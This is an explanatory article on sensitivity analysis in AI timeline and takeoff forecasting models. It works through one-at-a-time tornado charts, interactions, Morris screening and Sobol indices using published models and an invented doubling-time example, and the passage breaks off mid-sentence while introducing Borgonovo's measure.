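# Sensitivity analysis and value of information in AI forecasting models

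## What is tested when an AI forecast is tested for sensitivity?

A quantitative forecast of artificial intelligence (AI) calculates a date or a speed from estimates of present quantities and assumptions about how those quantities will change. The date may be the year in which AI becomes able to do all of a company's programming. The speed may be the number of years between AI that can do a fifth of office work and AI that can do all of it. Sensitivity analysis measures how much such a result changes when the estimates behind it change. Value-of-information analysis, a branch of decision theory, measures how much better a decision would turn out on average if the decision-maker could first estimate one of those quantities more precisely. Both are standard tools in engineering and health economics.

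Many estimates in AI forecasting are guesses, and one bad guess can make a careful model's forecast wrong. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, chose 2050 as her median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, says that date was about twenty years too late and attributes most of the error to one input, the yearly rate of improvement in algorithms.

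### From inputs to output

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) includes a forecast simple enough to work by hand. Tom Davidson defines takeoff as the period between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. He measured the distance between those points in effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Software that reaches the same result with a tenth of the computation increases effective compute tenfold.

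Davidson's best guess was that training the more capable AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute, a gap of four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). He estimated that human investment alone would raise the effective compute of the largest training run by about half an order of magnitude a year. Dividing four by one half gives eight years to close the gap. The gap and the yearly growth are the inputs, or parameters, which the modeller must supply. The division is the equation, and eight years is the output.

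The complete version, the Full Takeoff Model, has many more inputs and equations, some of which account for partly capable AI speeding up the research that leads to fully capable AI. With Davidson's best guess for every input, the model gives about five years.

A single run of a model doesn't show how uncertain its inputs are. Davidson thought one input, the gap, could plausibly be anything from about one order of magnitude to about eight. Modellers usually account for such uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulation. They give each uncertain input a probability distribution, which specifies a range of values and how likely each part of the range is. A computer draws a random value for every input from its distribution, solves the equations and stores the answer, repeating the process thousands of times. The answers form a distribution for the output. In Davidson's simulation, half the takeoffs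 took less than 2.9 years, a tenth less than 0.8 years and a tenth more than 12.5 years.

The median of 2.9 years is well below the five years from the best-guess run, although both come from the same model. The simulation excluded impossible combinations of inputs, since the gap on the way to fully capable AI cannot be large if such AI needs little compute. This lowered the median gap to about 3.3 orders of magnitude. The simulation also allowed for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy. A sensitivity test therefore has to specify its output exactly, because "the model's answer" could mean either the simulation's median or the best-guess result.

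### Spread, causes and worth

Forecasters use "sensitivity" loosely for three different questions: how uncertain the output is, which inputs cause that uncertainty, and which inputs would be worth learning about.

The spread of results in a Monte Carlo simulation shows how uncertain the output is, given the modeller's distributions. It does not show which inputs cause the uncertainty, because every input changes in every run. To find the causes, the modeller has to hold some inputs fixed while varying others, or sort the runs by the value of one input. Epoch AI, a research institute that wrote the code for Davidson's model, reports the two analyses separately in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. One report presents 10,000 Monte Carlo runs, and another presents an analysis of "parameter importance" that Epoch AI describes as superficial.

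Whether an input is worth learning depends on the decision at hand, its options and their consequences, none of which a forecasting model contains by itself. Suppose a company is considering a security upgrade that takes six months, and every plausible combination of inputs puts the dangerous milestone at least a year away. The company would start the upgrade now whatever it learned about the inputs, so for that decision, learning even the input that causes most of the spread has no value. Learning a less influential input can be quite valuable if the choice is close enough for a small shift in the forecast to change it. The time needed to measure an input also matters, since some would take years and others a few weeks.

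### Terms in common use

Several of the forecasting models start from the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR also reports an 80% horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a series it keeps up to date. The 80% horizon is shorter because the AI must succeed more often.

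The horizon describes how difficult tasks are, so an AI may finish a two-hour task in minutes. METR (2026) put the measurement error at about a factor of two in each direction, and larger for the newest models at that time. Horizons on tasks that involve operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. A forecast based on the horizon is therefore primarily about software work, and extending it to other work requires further assumptions.

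Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a stated kind of work. With an uplift of 2 in coding, programmers finish in one week what would have taken two weeks without AI. Research taste is skill at choosing, designing and learning from experiments. Forecasters often treat it separately from coding because a laboratory with unlimited programming labour could still run the wrong experiments.

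### Six published models

Cotra's model, known as biological anchors, treats computing power as the main bottleneck. Its two inputs are the compute needed to train a transformative AI with 2020 methods and the compute a developer could afford in each later year. According to Epoch AI's guide to the report, Cotra based the first input on six comparisons with biology, ranging from the computation a brain performs while a person grows up (a median of about 10^28 operations) to all the computation in the evolution of nervous systems (about 10^41). She gave the six a combined weight of 90% and left 10% for the chance that all of them were too low. She based the second input on projections of better algorithms, cheaper chips and higher spending. The model then gives the probability of transformative AI by each year, which is about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

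An input that is held fixed adds nothing to the spread of a model's output, however doubtful the input is. When Cotra released *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that many of its inputs were uncertain, and some of these were modelled as fixed trends without a distribution. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research criticised the assumptions about algorithms and chip prices for this reason. Astral Codex Ten suggests that giving them distributions might have let a formal sensitivity analysis flag them as crucial.

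Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) uses Cotra's distribution for the compute requirement and adds feedback from AI to research and investment. Its inputs include the compute requirement, the effective-compute gap, the growth of spending, the rate at which research gets harder, and the drag from tasks that AI cannot yet do. It estimates how long takeoff will last and when AI will be able to do all cognitive tasks. Its median year for the latter was 2043, compared with 2053 in Cotra's model.

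Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025) models the whole economy. One part converts investment in chips and research into effective compute, another converts effective compute into a share of automated tasks, and a third converts automation into output, part of which is reinvested in AI. Users set inputs such as the returns to research, the cost of expanding quickly, and the compute that full automation requires. The model then projects automation, investment, consumption and economic growth over time. Users can also switch two optional parts on or off, one for investors' uncertainty about AI and one for benefits of research that investors do not capture. These switches change the equations themselves.

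The timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, relies on measured performance rather than biology. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder". By their definition, a company has one when it could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each working 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

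One of their two methods extends the time-horizon trend. Its inputs are the present horizon, the horizon a superhuman coder needs, the doubling time, the chance that doublings get faster or slower, and adjustments for cost and unreleased models. The other method forecasts when AI will reach the top of a research engineering test, then adds time for harder challenges such as large codebases and work without ready feedback. Eli Lifland's median dates from the two methods were 2027 and 2028 in April 2025, and 2029 and 2030 after revisions in May.

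Lifland and Jurkovic later found a programming error that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to the milestone. The error had shifted the median by about nine months. Varying the inputs might not have revealed it, since every run used the same faulty code.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario, replaced this with the AI Futures Model. The new model combines the time-horizon trend with projections of a leading company's computing power and staff, and it includes the effect of AI on coding and on research taste. It forecasts dates for a series of milestones. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the Automated Coder as the point at which a company "would rather lay off all of their human software engineers" than give up AI for that work. The Superhuman AI Researcher can take over all of a company's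 AI research, and superintelligence is a later milestone. The project revises the model as evidence arrives. In the first quarter of 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and a later revision added coding uplift and company revenue as alternatives to the time horizon.

Thomas Kwa thought the AI Futures Model too complex and too dependent on time horizons. His replacement, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), has 8 inputs where the AI Futures Model has 33. Two equations carry it:

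S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

S is software efficiency, S′ is its rate of growth, L is human labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI has automated. People work only on the remaining tasks, so each of those tasks gets L/(1 − f) units of labour. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and computing power, and β sets how quickly further improvements become harder. In the second equation, σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute.

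The model calculates uplift from f, the fraction of tasks that AI does in negligible time. If AI does half the tasks, the same staff can finish the whole job twice as fast, and if it does 99%, a hundred times as fast. Kwa put f between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which implies an uplift between 1.33 and 2. He drew the inputs independently from triangular distributions, which peak at one value and fall in straight lines on either side. The median date for 99% automation was mid-to-late 2032. The model has no separate input for research taste, so no test of it can show whether research taste matters.

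These models forecast different milestones, which partly explains why their dates differ. It also partly explains why they rank inputs differently, since an input that determines when coding is automated may have little effect on how quickly later milestones follow.

### An illustrative model

A small invented model makes the methods easier to follow than any of the published ones. All its figures are illustrative. The best AI today has a time horizon of 27 hours, and some milestone requires n further doublings. The first doubling takes d months, and each later one takes g times as long as the one before it. The total time to the milestone, in months, is

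T = d + dg + dg² + … + dg^(n − 1) = d(1 − g^n)/(1 − g),

or simply T = d × n when g = 1.

In the base case, d = 4, n = 7 and g = 1, so T = 28 months. Seven doublings multiply the horizon by 128, from 27 hours to about 3,460 hours, or 1.7 working years at 2,000 hours a year.

Small departures of the growth factor g from 1 accumulate over successive doublings. With g = 0.9, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so growth is faster than exponential. The seven doubling times shrink from 4 months to 2.13, and their total falls from 28 months to about 21. If this pattern continued indefinitely, the horizon would become infinite after d/(1 − g) = 40 months. Lifland and Jurkovic used the same 10% step in their own model and gave such acceleration a probability of 40% to 45%.

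The number of doublings depends on the time horizon the milestone requires, which is disputed. Lifland's median estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder needs was ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. In working time, that interval is about 3 to about 16 doublings from a starting horizon of 27 hours. An error in the estimate of today's horizon also changes the number of doublings. If the true figure were half of 27 hours, the milestone would be one doubling further away, which adds four months in the base case.

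## What does changing one input at a time reveal, and what does it miss?

The simplest way to compare the invented model's three inputs (d, n and g) is to change each one separately and see how much the total time T changes. Most published sensitivity analyses do only this. *Present challenges in sensitivity analysis* (Saltelli, 2016) cites a survey in which only 4% of papers with a sensitivity analysis used any other approach.

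### Building a tornado chart

A one-at-a-time analysis has five steps:

1. Choose a base case, usually the best guess for every input, and run the model.
2. Choose a low and a high value for each input.
3. Run the model with one input at its low value and again at its high value, keeping every other input at its base value.
4. Record the swing, which is the difference between the two results. Return the input to its base value and repeat the test with the next one.
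5. Draw a horizontal bar for each input, from one result to the other, and sort the bars with the longest at the top.

This is called a tornado chart because the sorted bars narrow towards the bottom like a funnel. A model with k inputs needs 2k + 1 runs, so a chart of all 33 inputs of the AI Futures Model would need 67.

In the "parameter importance" analysis of the Full Takeoff Model, Davidson gave each input a "conservative" value, which slows takeoff, and an "aggressive" value, which speeds it up. He then moved each input between its two values while holding the others fixed.

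Each output needs its own chart, because the same change to an input can move one output down and another up. In Davidson's model, if the compute requirement for fully capable AI stays fixed, a smaller effective-compute gap shortens takeoff but delays its end, because AI that can help with research arrives later.

For the invented model, with a base case of d = 4, n = 7 and g = 1, the illustrative results in months are:

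| Input | Low and high values | T at low value | T at high value | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of doublings, n | 4 and 12 | 16 | 48 | 32 |
| First doubling time, d | 3 and 6 | 21 | 42 | 21 |
| Growth factor, g | 0.85 and 1.05 | 18.1 | 32.6 | 14.5 |

The growth factor ranks last. On this evidence, a forecaster with limited time would study the number of doublings first and might leave the growth factor at 1. The ranking depends partly on the low and high values the modeller chooses.

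### Swings and slopes

A swing measures how much the output changes when an input moves across its whole plausible range, while a derivative measures the change per unit of input for a very small move from the base case. Since months and growth factors have different units, modellers often convert derivatives to elasticities, which give the percentage change in the output for a 1% change in the input.

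The two measures can rank inputs in opposite orders. In the illustrative base case, lengthening d by 1% lengthens T by 1%, and the same is true of n if it can take fractional values. The derivative with respect to g, at g = 1, is

∂T/∂g = d × n(n − 1)/2 = 4 × 21 = 84 months per unit of g.

Raising g from 1 to 1.01 therefore adds about 0.84 months to a total of 28, or 3%. The growth factor g has the highest elasticity of the three inputs but the smallest swing, because its range is only 20% of its base value, compared with 75% for d and 114% for n. Elasticity would be more useful for deciding how precisely to measure g, and swing for judging how much the present uncertainty about g affects the forecast.

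Derivatives also become unreliable away from the base case if the output follows a curve. A slope of 84 predicts that T will fall to 15.4 months at g = 0.85, but the true figure is 18.1. In the simple version of Davidson's calculation, halving the gap reduces the time from eight years to two or three, not four. This is because developers can cross about one order of magnitude quickly by giving the largest training run a bigger share of the world's AI chips, and that order of magnitude is a larger fraction of a smaller gap.

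### An interaction missing from the chart

The tornado chart tested g only with seven doublings. Testing it with other values of n as well gives a two-way table. These are the illustrative results in months, with d = 4:

| | n = 4 | n = 7 | n = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.85 | 12.7 | 18.1 | 22.9 |
| g = 1 | 16 | 28 | 48 |
| g = 1.05 | 17.2 | 32.6 | 63.7 |
| Swing from g | 4.5 | 14.5 | 40.8 |

With twelve doublings, the same range of g moves the result by about 41 months instead of 14.5. A tornado chart drawn around n = 12 would rank g first, ahead of d (36 months) and n (32 months). Only the base value of n has changed, from 7 to 12, and the modeller already considered both values plausible.

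The difference arises because the growth factor compounds, so its effect increases with the number of doublings the milestone requires. At g = 1.05, the seventh doubling takes 1.34 times as long as the first, and the twelfth takes 1.71 times as long. At g = 0.85, those ratios are 0.38 and 0.17.

The effect of g depends on n, so the two inputs interact. The size of the interaction is the error from adding their separate effects. Starting from 28 months, raising n to 12 adds 20 months and raising g to 1.05 adds 4.6, so addition predicts 52.6 months, but the model gives 63.7. With g = 0.85 instead, the error is larger and addition predicts too high a figure, 38.1 months, when the model gives 22.9.

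Forecasters disagree about how many doublings separate today's AI from automated coding, so they may also disagree about whether the growth factor is worth studying. It barely matters to someone who expects four more doublings, but it is the most important input in the model for someone who expects twelve. Tornado charts drawn around these two base cases would rank the growth factor differently, and both could be correct.

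Davidson thought that, in his model, for fully capable AI not to arrive by 2060, the compute requirement would probably have to be very large and the gap between partly and fully capable AI would have to be narrow. Even with a large requirement, a wide gap would let partly capable AI arrive early and speed up the remaining research. A chart that varies the requirement and the gap separately doesn't show the effect of this combination.

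### The unexplored corners

Changing one input at a time covers a smaller share of the possible input combinations as a model gains inputs. Vidal (2013) illustrates this in *The Beginning and the End* with two inputs that can each take three values. The nine possible combinations form a square grid. One-at-a-time runs cover the centre and the four points directly above, below and beside it, but miss the four corners. With three inputs, these runs cover 7 of 27 combinations, and with ten inputs they cover 21 of 59,049.

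*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) uses geometry to show how little of the input space one-at-a-time runs can cover when a model has many inputs. Suppose every input is rescaled so that its range has length one, with the base case in the middle. The possible combinations of two inputs then fill a square, those of three fill a cube, and those of more fill a hypercube. One-at-a-time runs never go further than one half from the centre, so they all lie within a circle or sphere that just touches the sides. The circle fills about 78% of the square, the sphere about 52% of the cube, and the ten-dimensional equivalent about 0.25% of its hypercube. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) concludes that the method leaves more than 99.75% of a ten-input space unexplored.

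For k inputs the share is π^(k/2) / (2^k × Γ(k/2 + 1)), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. It is about 1.6% for the 8 inputs of Thomas Kwa's model and about 2 × 10^−16 for the 33 inputs of the AI Futures Model. Even these figures overstate the method's coverage, because the runs lie on a thin cross inside the sphere rather than filling it. For this reason, *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), a study of batteries, calls the ten-input figure a "very generous upper bound".

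The unexplored share is a poor guide to how wrong a ranking will be, though. A thousand random runs also occupy no volume, since each is a single point, but they can fall anywhere, including near the corners, where they may reveal an interaction. One-at-a-time analysis loses nothing by staying on the cross if the inputs don't interact, but the modeller cannot find out whether they do from runs that all lie on the cross.

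In the invented model, changing one input at a time produces tornado bars that run from 16 to 48 months. If all three inputs take their low values together, T is 9.6 months, and if all three take their high values, it is 95.5 months. These figures don't show how likely such extremes are, but they do show that the forecast can fall well outside the longest bar.

### When one at a time is enough

Saltelli and colleagues accept one-at-a-time analysis for a model that the modeller has proved to be linear. For comparing swings, it is enough that the model is additive, meaning that its output is a sum of separate terms, one for each input. Each input's swing is then the same from any base case, even when the terms are curved, so the tornado chart is exact.

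Many forecasting models multiply quantities instead of adding them, but logarithms turn products into sums. With g = 1, the invented model becomes T = d × n. The swing in months from changing d grows with n, but doubling d always doubles T. A tornado chart that records ratios would therefore give d and n bars that stay the same whatever the base case. This helps with a quantity such as effective compute, which is a product of several factors. The effect of the growth factor g still depends on the number of doublings, even as a ratio. Raising g from 0.85 to 1.05 multiplies T by 1.35 over four doublings, by 1.80 over seven and by 2.78 over twelve.

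Changing one input at a time needs few runs, and its chart is easy to read. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) adds that changing one input from a base case that already works is less likely to make the program fail than changing several at once. If the output changes, the modeller knows which input caused it, which helps with finding bugs. In the invented model, more doublings must always take more time, so a bar for n that pointed the wrong way would reveal an error in the code.

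Saltelli and colleagues, who criticize changing one input at a time, reasonably argue that changing many inputs together exposes more bugs because it tests combinations that nobody has tried. They say such an analysis usually finds at least one. The two methods work well together, since changing one input at a time can then help locate the bugs that changing many has exposed.

They also give a less flattering explanation for the method's popularity, taken from the economist Edward Leamer. Moving all the inputs at once may produce a range so wide that the forecast looks useless to whoever commissioned it. For example, a range of 9.6 to 95.5 months is harder to present than a range of 16 to 48 months.

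### Remedies that stay simple

A two-way table like the one above is the most direct way to check a suspected interaction. Three inputs make only 3 pairs, but 8 make 28 and 33 make 528, so the modeller has to choose which pairs to test by thinking about the equations. A quantity that compounds, such as g, is an obvious one to test against the number of periods over which it compounds. Each table also holds the remaining inputs fixed, so it can still miss an interaction among three inputs.

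Another remedy is to draw the tornado chart around several base cases. If the order of the bars stays the same, the ranking is more credible. Each base case should combine values that could plausibly occur together. Davidson thought that a high compute requirement would tend to come with a wide gap, so changing the requirement alone produces combinations he considered less likely. In one comparison he changed both. With a requirement of 10^33 operations and a gap of three orders of magnitude, his model predicted AI that could automate all cognitive work in 2038. The date was 2044 with 10^36 operations and a gap of four orders of magnitude, and 2050 with 10^39 and a gap of six.

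Morris screening, which the statistician Max Morris introduced in 1991, automates changing one input at a time from many base cases. The computer picks a random starting point and moves one input by a fixed step. It leaves that input at its new value, moves the next one, and continues until every input has moved once. The change in the output at each move, divided by the step size, is called an "elementary effect". As *Mathematical modeling and sensitivity analysis of hypoxia-activated drugs* (2025) explains, a path through k inputs takes k + 1 runs, so r paths take r(k + 1). Ten paths would need 90 runs for Kwa's model and 340 for the AI Futures Model.

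The modeller then calculates two figures for each input. The first is the average size of its elementary effects, ignoring their signs, which measures its overall influence. Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007) recommended ignoring the signs because positive and negative effects could otherwise cancel out. The second is the standard deviation of the effects, which measures how much the input's influence varies across the input space. According to *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014), the two figures sort inputs into three groups: those with negligible effects, those with large linear effects and no interactions, and those with large effects that are non-linear or involve interactions.

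*Time-varying sensitivity analysis for mixing in chaotic flows* (2025) gives rules of thumb for interpreting the ratio of the standard deviation to the average. A ratio of up to 0.1 suggests an almost linear effect. Between 0.1 and 1, the output probably rises or falls fairly steadily with the input, though not in a straight line. A ratio of 1 or more suggests strong interactions or an effect that changes direction.

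If each input in the invented model can take only a low or a high value, every combination can be calculated. Moving g from 0.85 to 1.05 adds 3.4 months to T when d and n are both low, and 61.2 when both are high. The other two combinations of d and n give increases of 6.7 and 30.6 months. The four increases average 25.5 months, with a standard deviation of about 23, or 0.9 times the average. The average increases for n and d are 31.8 and 21.8 months, so g now ranks second. T always rises with g, but the size of the increase depends heavily on the other inputs.

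In this small case, the variation can only come from interactions, because g always changes between the same two values. With more than two values per input, a curved response would also produce variation. *Application of Stochastic and Deterministic Techniques for Uncertainty Quantification and Sensitivity Analysis* (2019) reports Morris's warning that his method cannot separate the two causes. Screening is therefore best for deciding which inputs to drop and which to examine more closely.

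The last remedy is to plot the output against one input while drawing the others at random from their distributions. Each point on the curve is an average or median over many settings of the other inputs, not a result from one base case. Suppose that in the invented model every value within the three ranges is equally likely, with n a whole number. As g goes from 0.85 to 1.05, the mean of T rises by 22.9 months, from 21.1 to 44.0. The mean changes by 27.0 months across the range of n and by 20.5 across the range of d. Sobol indices use the same kind of average to calculate each input's share of the output's variance.

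In his research note for METR, Kwa plotted his model's median year of 99% automation against one input at a time. The inputs that delayed that year most were β, the rate at which software improvements get harder, and 1/v, the slowness of automation. Even with β at 0.9, the median year was 2034. Raising 1/v pushed the median into 2036 only above 3.6, a value at which going from 50% to 73% automation takes a 37-fold gain in efficiency. Kwa concluded that dates after 2036 would require both inputs to be high, but he inferred this from two separate curves. A table that varies β and 1/v together would test it directly.

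## How do Sobol indices divide a forecast's uncertainty?

A Sobol index is the share of an output's variance that comes from one input, or from several inputs acting together. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The mathematician Ilya Sobol introduced the indices in 1993. They come from runs in which every input varies at once, so they cover combinations of extreme input values that a tornado chart misses because it varies one input at a time.

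### What learning one input would remove

The calculation starts from the law of total variance. For an output Y and an input X_i,

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X_i]) + E[Var(Y | X_i)].

E[Y | X_i] is the mean output among runs that share the same value of X_i. The first term on the right measures how much that mean moves as X_i changes. The second is the variance that remains, on average, once X_i is known. Dividing the first term by the total gives the first-order index:

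S_i = Var(E[Y | X_i]) / Var(Y).

The invented model is small enough to work by hand when g = 1, so that T = d × n. All its figures are again illustrative. Suppose the first doubling takes either 3 or 5 months and the milestone needs either 4.2 or 9.8 doublings (fractions are allowed here), with every combination equally likely. The means are 4 and 7, as in the base case. The coefficients of variation, which are the standard deviations divided by the means, are 0.25 for d and 0.4 for n. The possible results in months are:

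| | n = 4.2 | n = 9.8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 3 | 12.6 | 29.4 | 21 |
| d = 5 | 21 | 49 | 35 |
| Mean | 16.8 | 39.2 | 28 |

The four results have a variance of 182.28 and a standard deviation of 13.5 months. The means for the two values of d are 7 months above and below 28, so their variance is 49, and S_d = 49/182.28 = 0.27. The means for the two values of n are 11.2 months above and below 28, so their variance is 125.44, and S_n = 125.44/182.28 = 0.69.

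Any other independent distributions with the same coefficients of variation would give the same indices. If a is the coefficient for d and b the coefficient for n, the variance of T divided by its squared mean is a² + b² + a²b². Therefore

S_d = a² / (a² + b² + a²b²) = 0.0625 / 0.2325 = 0.27,

and S_n has b² = 0.16 on top instead.

An index of 0.27 for d means that learning d would reduce the variance by 27% on average, but a reduction of that size lowers the standard deviation by only about 14%, from 13.5 months to 11.5. Because the index averages over the values d might take, the actual reduction could be larger or smaller. The remaining standard deviation would be 8.4 months if d turned out to be 3, but 14 months if d turned out to be 5, which would leave the forecaster slightly less certain of the date than before.

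### Interactions and the total index

The two first-order indices add up to 0.96, and the remaining 0.04 is the interaction between d and n. For d = 3 and n = 4.2, adding their separate effects gives 28 − 7 − 11.2 = 9.8 months, which is 2.8 months below the correct 12.6. The other three combinations also differ from their sums by 2.8 months, two falling below and one above. The four errors have a variance of 7.84, which is 4% of the total variance.

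With more inputs, the same procedure splits the variance into a term for each input, a term for each pair, a term for each group of three, and so on:

Var(Y) = Σ V_i + Σ V_ij + Σ V_ijk + … + V_12…k.

Statisticians call this a functional analysis of variance. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) recommends Sobol indices to modellers who can run their model enough times, partly because each term is easy to interpret as a proportion of the variance. However, a model with k inputs has 2^k − 1 terms. Two inputs give 3 terms and three give 7, but the 33 inputs of the AI Futures Model would give about 8.6 billion.

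In 1996 Toshimitsu Homma and Andrea Saltelli proposed a single figure that collects every term in which an input appears. This total index is

ST_i = 1 − Var(E[Y | X_~i]) / Var(Y),

where X_~i means all inputs except X_i. *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026) describes it as the fraction of the variance that would remain if the modeller could fix every other input. In the worked example ST_d is 0.31 and ST_n is 0.73. They add up to 1.04 because both include the interaction.

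The gap between an input's two indices shows how much of its influence depends on other inputs. The first-order index is the better guide to which input to learn first, because it measures how much uncertainty learning that input alone would remove on average. The total index is the better guide to which inputs the modeller can stop varying, because an input with a first-order index of zero may still affect the result through its interactions. If the total index is also zero, the modeller can fix the input at any value in its range without affecting the result.

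The growth factor g shows why both are necessary. Suppose again that every value is equally likely between 3 and 6 months for d, between 0.85 and 1.05 for g, and among the whole numbers from 4 to 12 for n. The illustrative indices are:

| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Number of doublings, n | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Growth factor, g | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| First doubling time, d | 0.20 | 0.23 |

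The tornado chart drawn around seven doublings ranked g last, but by Sobol indices g ranks second and is involved in a third of the variance. Interactions account for 11% of the variance, and the interaction between g and n makes up 8 of those 11 percentage points. A forecaster who had set g to 1 because of the tornado chart would have removed g's contribution from the model without noticing.

### Estimating the indices from runs

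Most forecasting models are too complicated for exact calculation. A modeller could fix one input at each of 1,000 values and run the model 1,000 times at each, but that would take a million runs for every input. The usual method, known as pick-freeze, gets much more out of each run:

1. Draw N random sets of inputs and store them in a table A, with a row for each set and a column for each input. Draw N more sets independently and store them in a table B.
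2. For each input, copy A and replace that input's column with the same column from B. This makes k hybrid tables.
3. Run the model on every row of A, B and the hybrid tables.
4. Compare B with the hybrid table for input i. Matching rows share only the value of X_i, so the covariance between their outputs estimates Var(E[Y | X_i]). Divide it by Var(Y) to get the first-order index.
5. Compare A with the same hybrid table. Matching rows differ only in X_i, so half the average squared difference between their outputs estimates the variance that would remain if all the other inputs were known. Divide it by Var(Y) to get the total index.

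For example, a row of A might contain d = 3 and n = 9.8, and the matching row of B might contain d = 5 and n = 4.2. The hybrid row for d contains d = 5 and n = 9.8. The three rows give 29.4, 21 and 49 months, and the difference between 29.4 and 49 is the effect of changing d alone.

The method needs N(k + 2) runs. With N = 1,000, that is 5,000 for the invented model, 10,000 for Thomas Kwa's 8 inputs and 35,000 for the AI Futures Model's 33 inputs. A tornado chart of the same 33 inputs needs 67. The 35,000 runs take about ten hours at one second each, and more than three weeks at one minute each. Leaving out the total indices saves only N runs. *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis* (2025) gives N(k + 1) runs for all the first-order indices. The same paper gives 2^k × N runs for every index, including those for all the interactions, which is 8.6 trillion runs for 33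 inputs.

A thousand rows may still be too few. The sampling error falls only with the square root of N, and the estimate for an unimportant input can come out negative, so modellers should publish the indices with error margins. The software package that *sensobol* (2021) describes can reduce the error somewhat by filling the tables with quasi-random numbers, which spread more evenly than random ones, although ordinary random numbers may do better when high-order interactions are important. In *Monte Carlo estimators of first- and total-orders Sobol' indices*, Azzini, Mara and Rosati (2020) found their own newer strategy more accurate than the usual one.

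If the model is slow, the modeller can run it a limited number of times, fit a surrogate (a simpler function that approximates the model and runs almost instantly), and compute the indices from the surrogate. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* does this for a model of the strength of metals, with a surrogate fitted to 1,000 runs. But the surrogate may behave differently from the model, and *Efficient computation of Sobol' indices for stochastic models* (2016) called it a largely open question how well a surrogate's indices reflect those of the original. The risk is probably greater for takeoff models than for many others, because a small change in an input can determine whether progress accelerates or fades, and a smooth surrogate may blur the boundary between the two.

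### Milestones that never arrive

An AI forecast may include runs in which the milestone never happens or happens after the simulation ends. When Epoch AI simulated Davidson's model, 11% of the runs had not reached full automation of the economy by 2100. Those runs have no date, so the variance of the date is undefined until the modeller decides what to enter for them.

The value entered for runs in which progress stops can strongly affect the indices. Suppose that progress stops for good in a tenth of the invented model's runs, while the rest keep a mean of 28 months and a standard deviation of 13.5. If the modeller enters 120 months for the stopped runs, the difference between them and the other runs accounts for 82% of the variance. With 600 months, it accounts for more than 99%. The Sobol indices would then mostly measure which inputs stop progress, and would give very little information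 about the date.

Dropping the stopped runs is no better, because it changes the question to when the milestone arrives, if it ever does. It also makes previously independent inputs dependent, since a run with a slow doubling time might be kept only when the milestone needs few doublings.

A cleaner solution is to make the output 1 if the milestone arrives by a set year and 0 if it doesn't, so a run without a date counts as 0. If p is the share of runs with an output of 1, the variance is p(1 − p), and the indices follow from the same formulas as before.

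The results depend heavily on the deadline. In the four-outcome example, a deadline of 24 months separates the two runs with n = 4.2 from the two with n = 9.8, so the number of doublings has an index of 1 and the doubling time has an index of 0. With a deadline of 36 months, only the slowest combination is late. Each input then has a first-order index of one third. The interaction, which was only 4% of the variance of the date, accounts for the remaining third because missing the deadline now requires both inputs to be high.

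An analysis with a single deadline treats a milestone that arrives a month late the same as one that arrives a century late. A forecaster should therefore use the deadline that matters to the decision, or repeat the analysis with several deadlines and plot how the indices change.

### Long right tails

Even when the milestone arrives in every run, a few very late dates can dominate the variance. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives Eli Lifland's forecast for the Automated Coder after he used his judgement to adjust the model's results. His 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles were 2027.5, 2032.5 and 2085. The 90th percentile is 52.5 years after the median, and the 10th is 5 years before it. Because variance squares distances, the later one counts about 110 times as much.

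With such a distribution, a Sobol analysis of the date mainly shows what makes progress very slow. That may not much interest a reader who wants to know whether to expect the Automated Coder in 2028 or 2032. The estimates are also unstable because a few extreme runs can change them.

One remedy is to take the logarithm of the time remaining before calculating the indices, so that a doubling of the wait counts as much as a halving. In the four-outcome example, this turns the product d × n into a sum, which removes the interaction and gives indices of 0.27 for d and 0.73 for n. If the milestone might never arrive, the reciprocal, 1/T, can be used instead, because an infinite wait has a reciprocal of zero but no finite logarithm.

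Another remedy is to stop using variance. In 2007 Emanuele Borgonovo proposed a "moment-independent" measure, so called because it uses the output's whole distribution instead of a summary such as the mean or variance:

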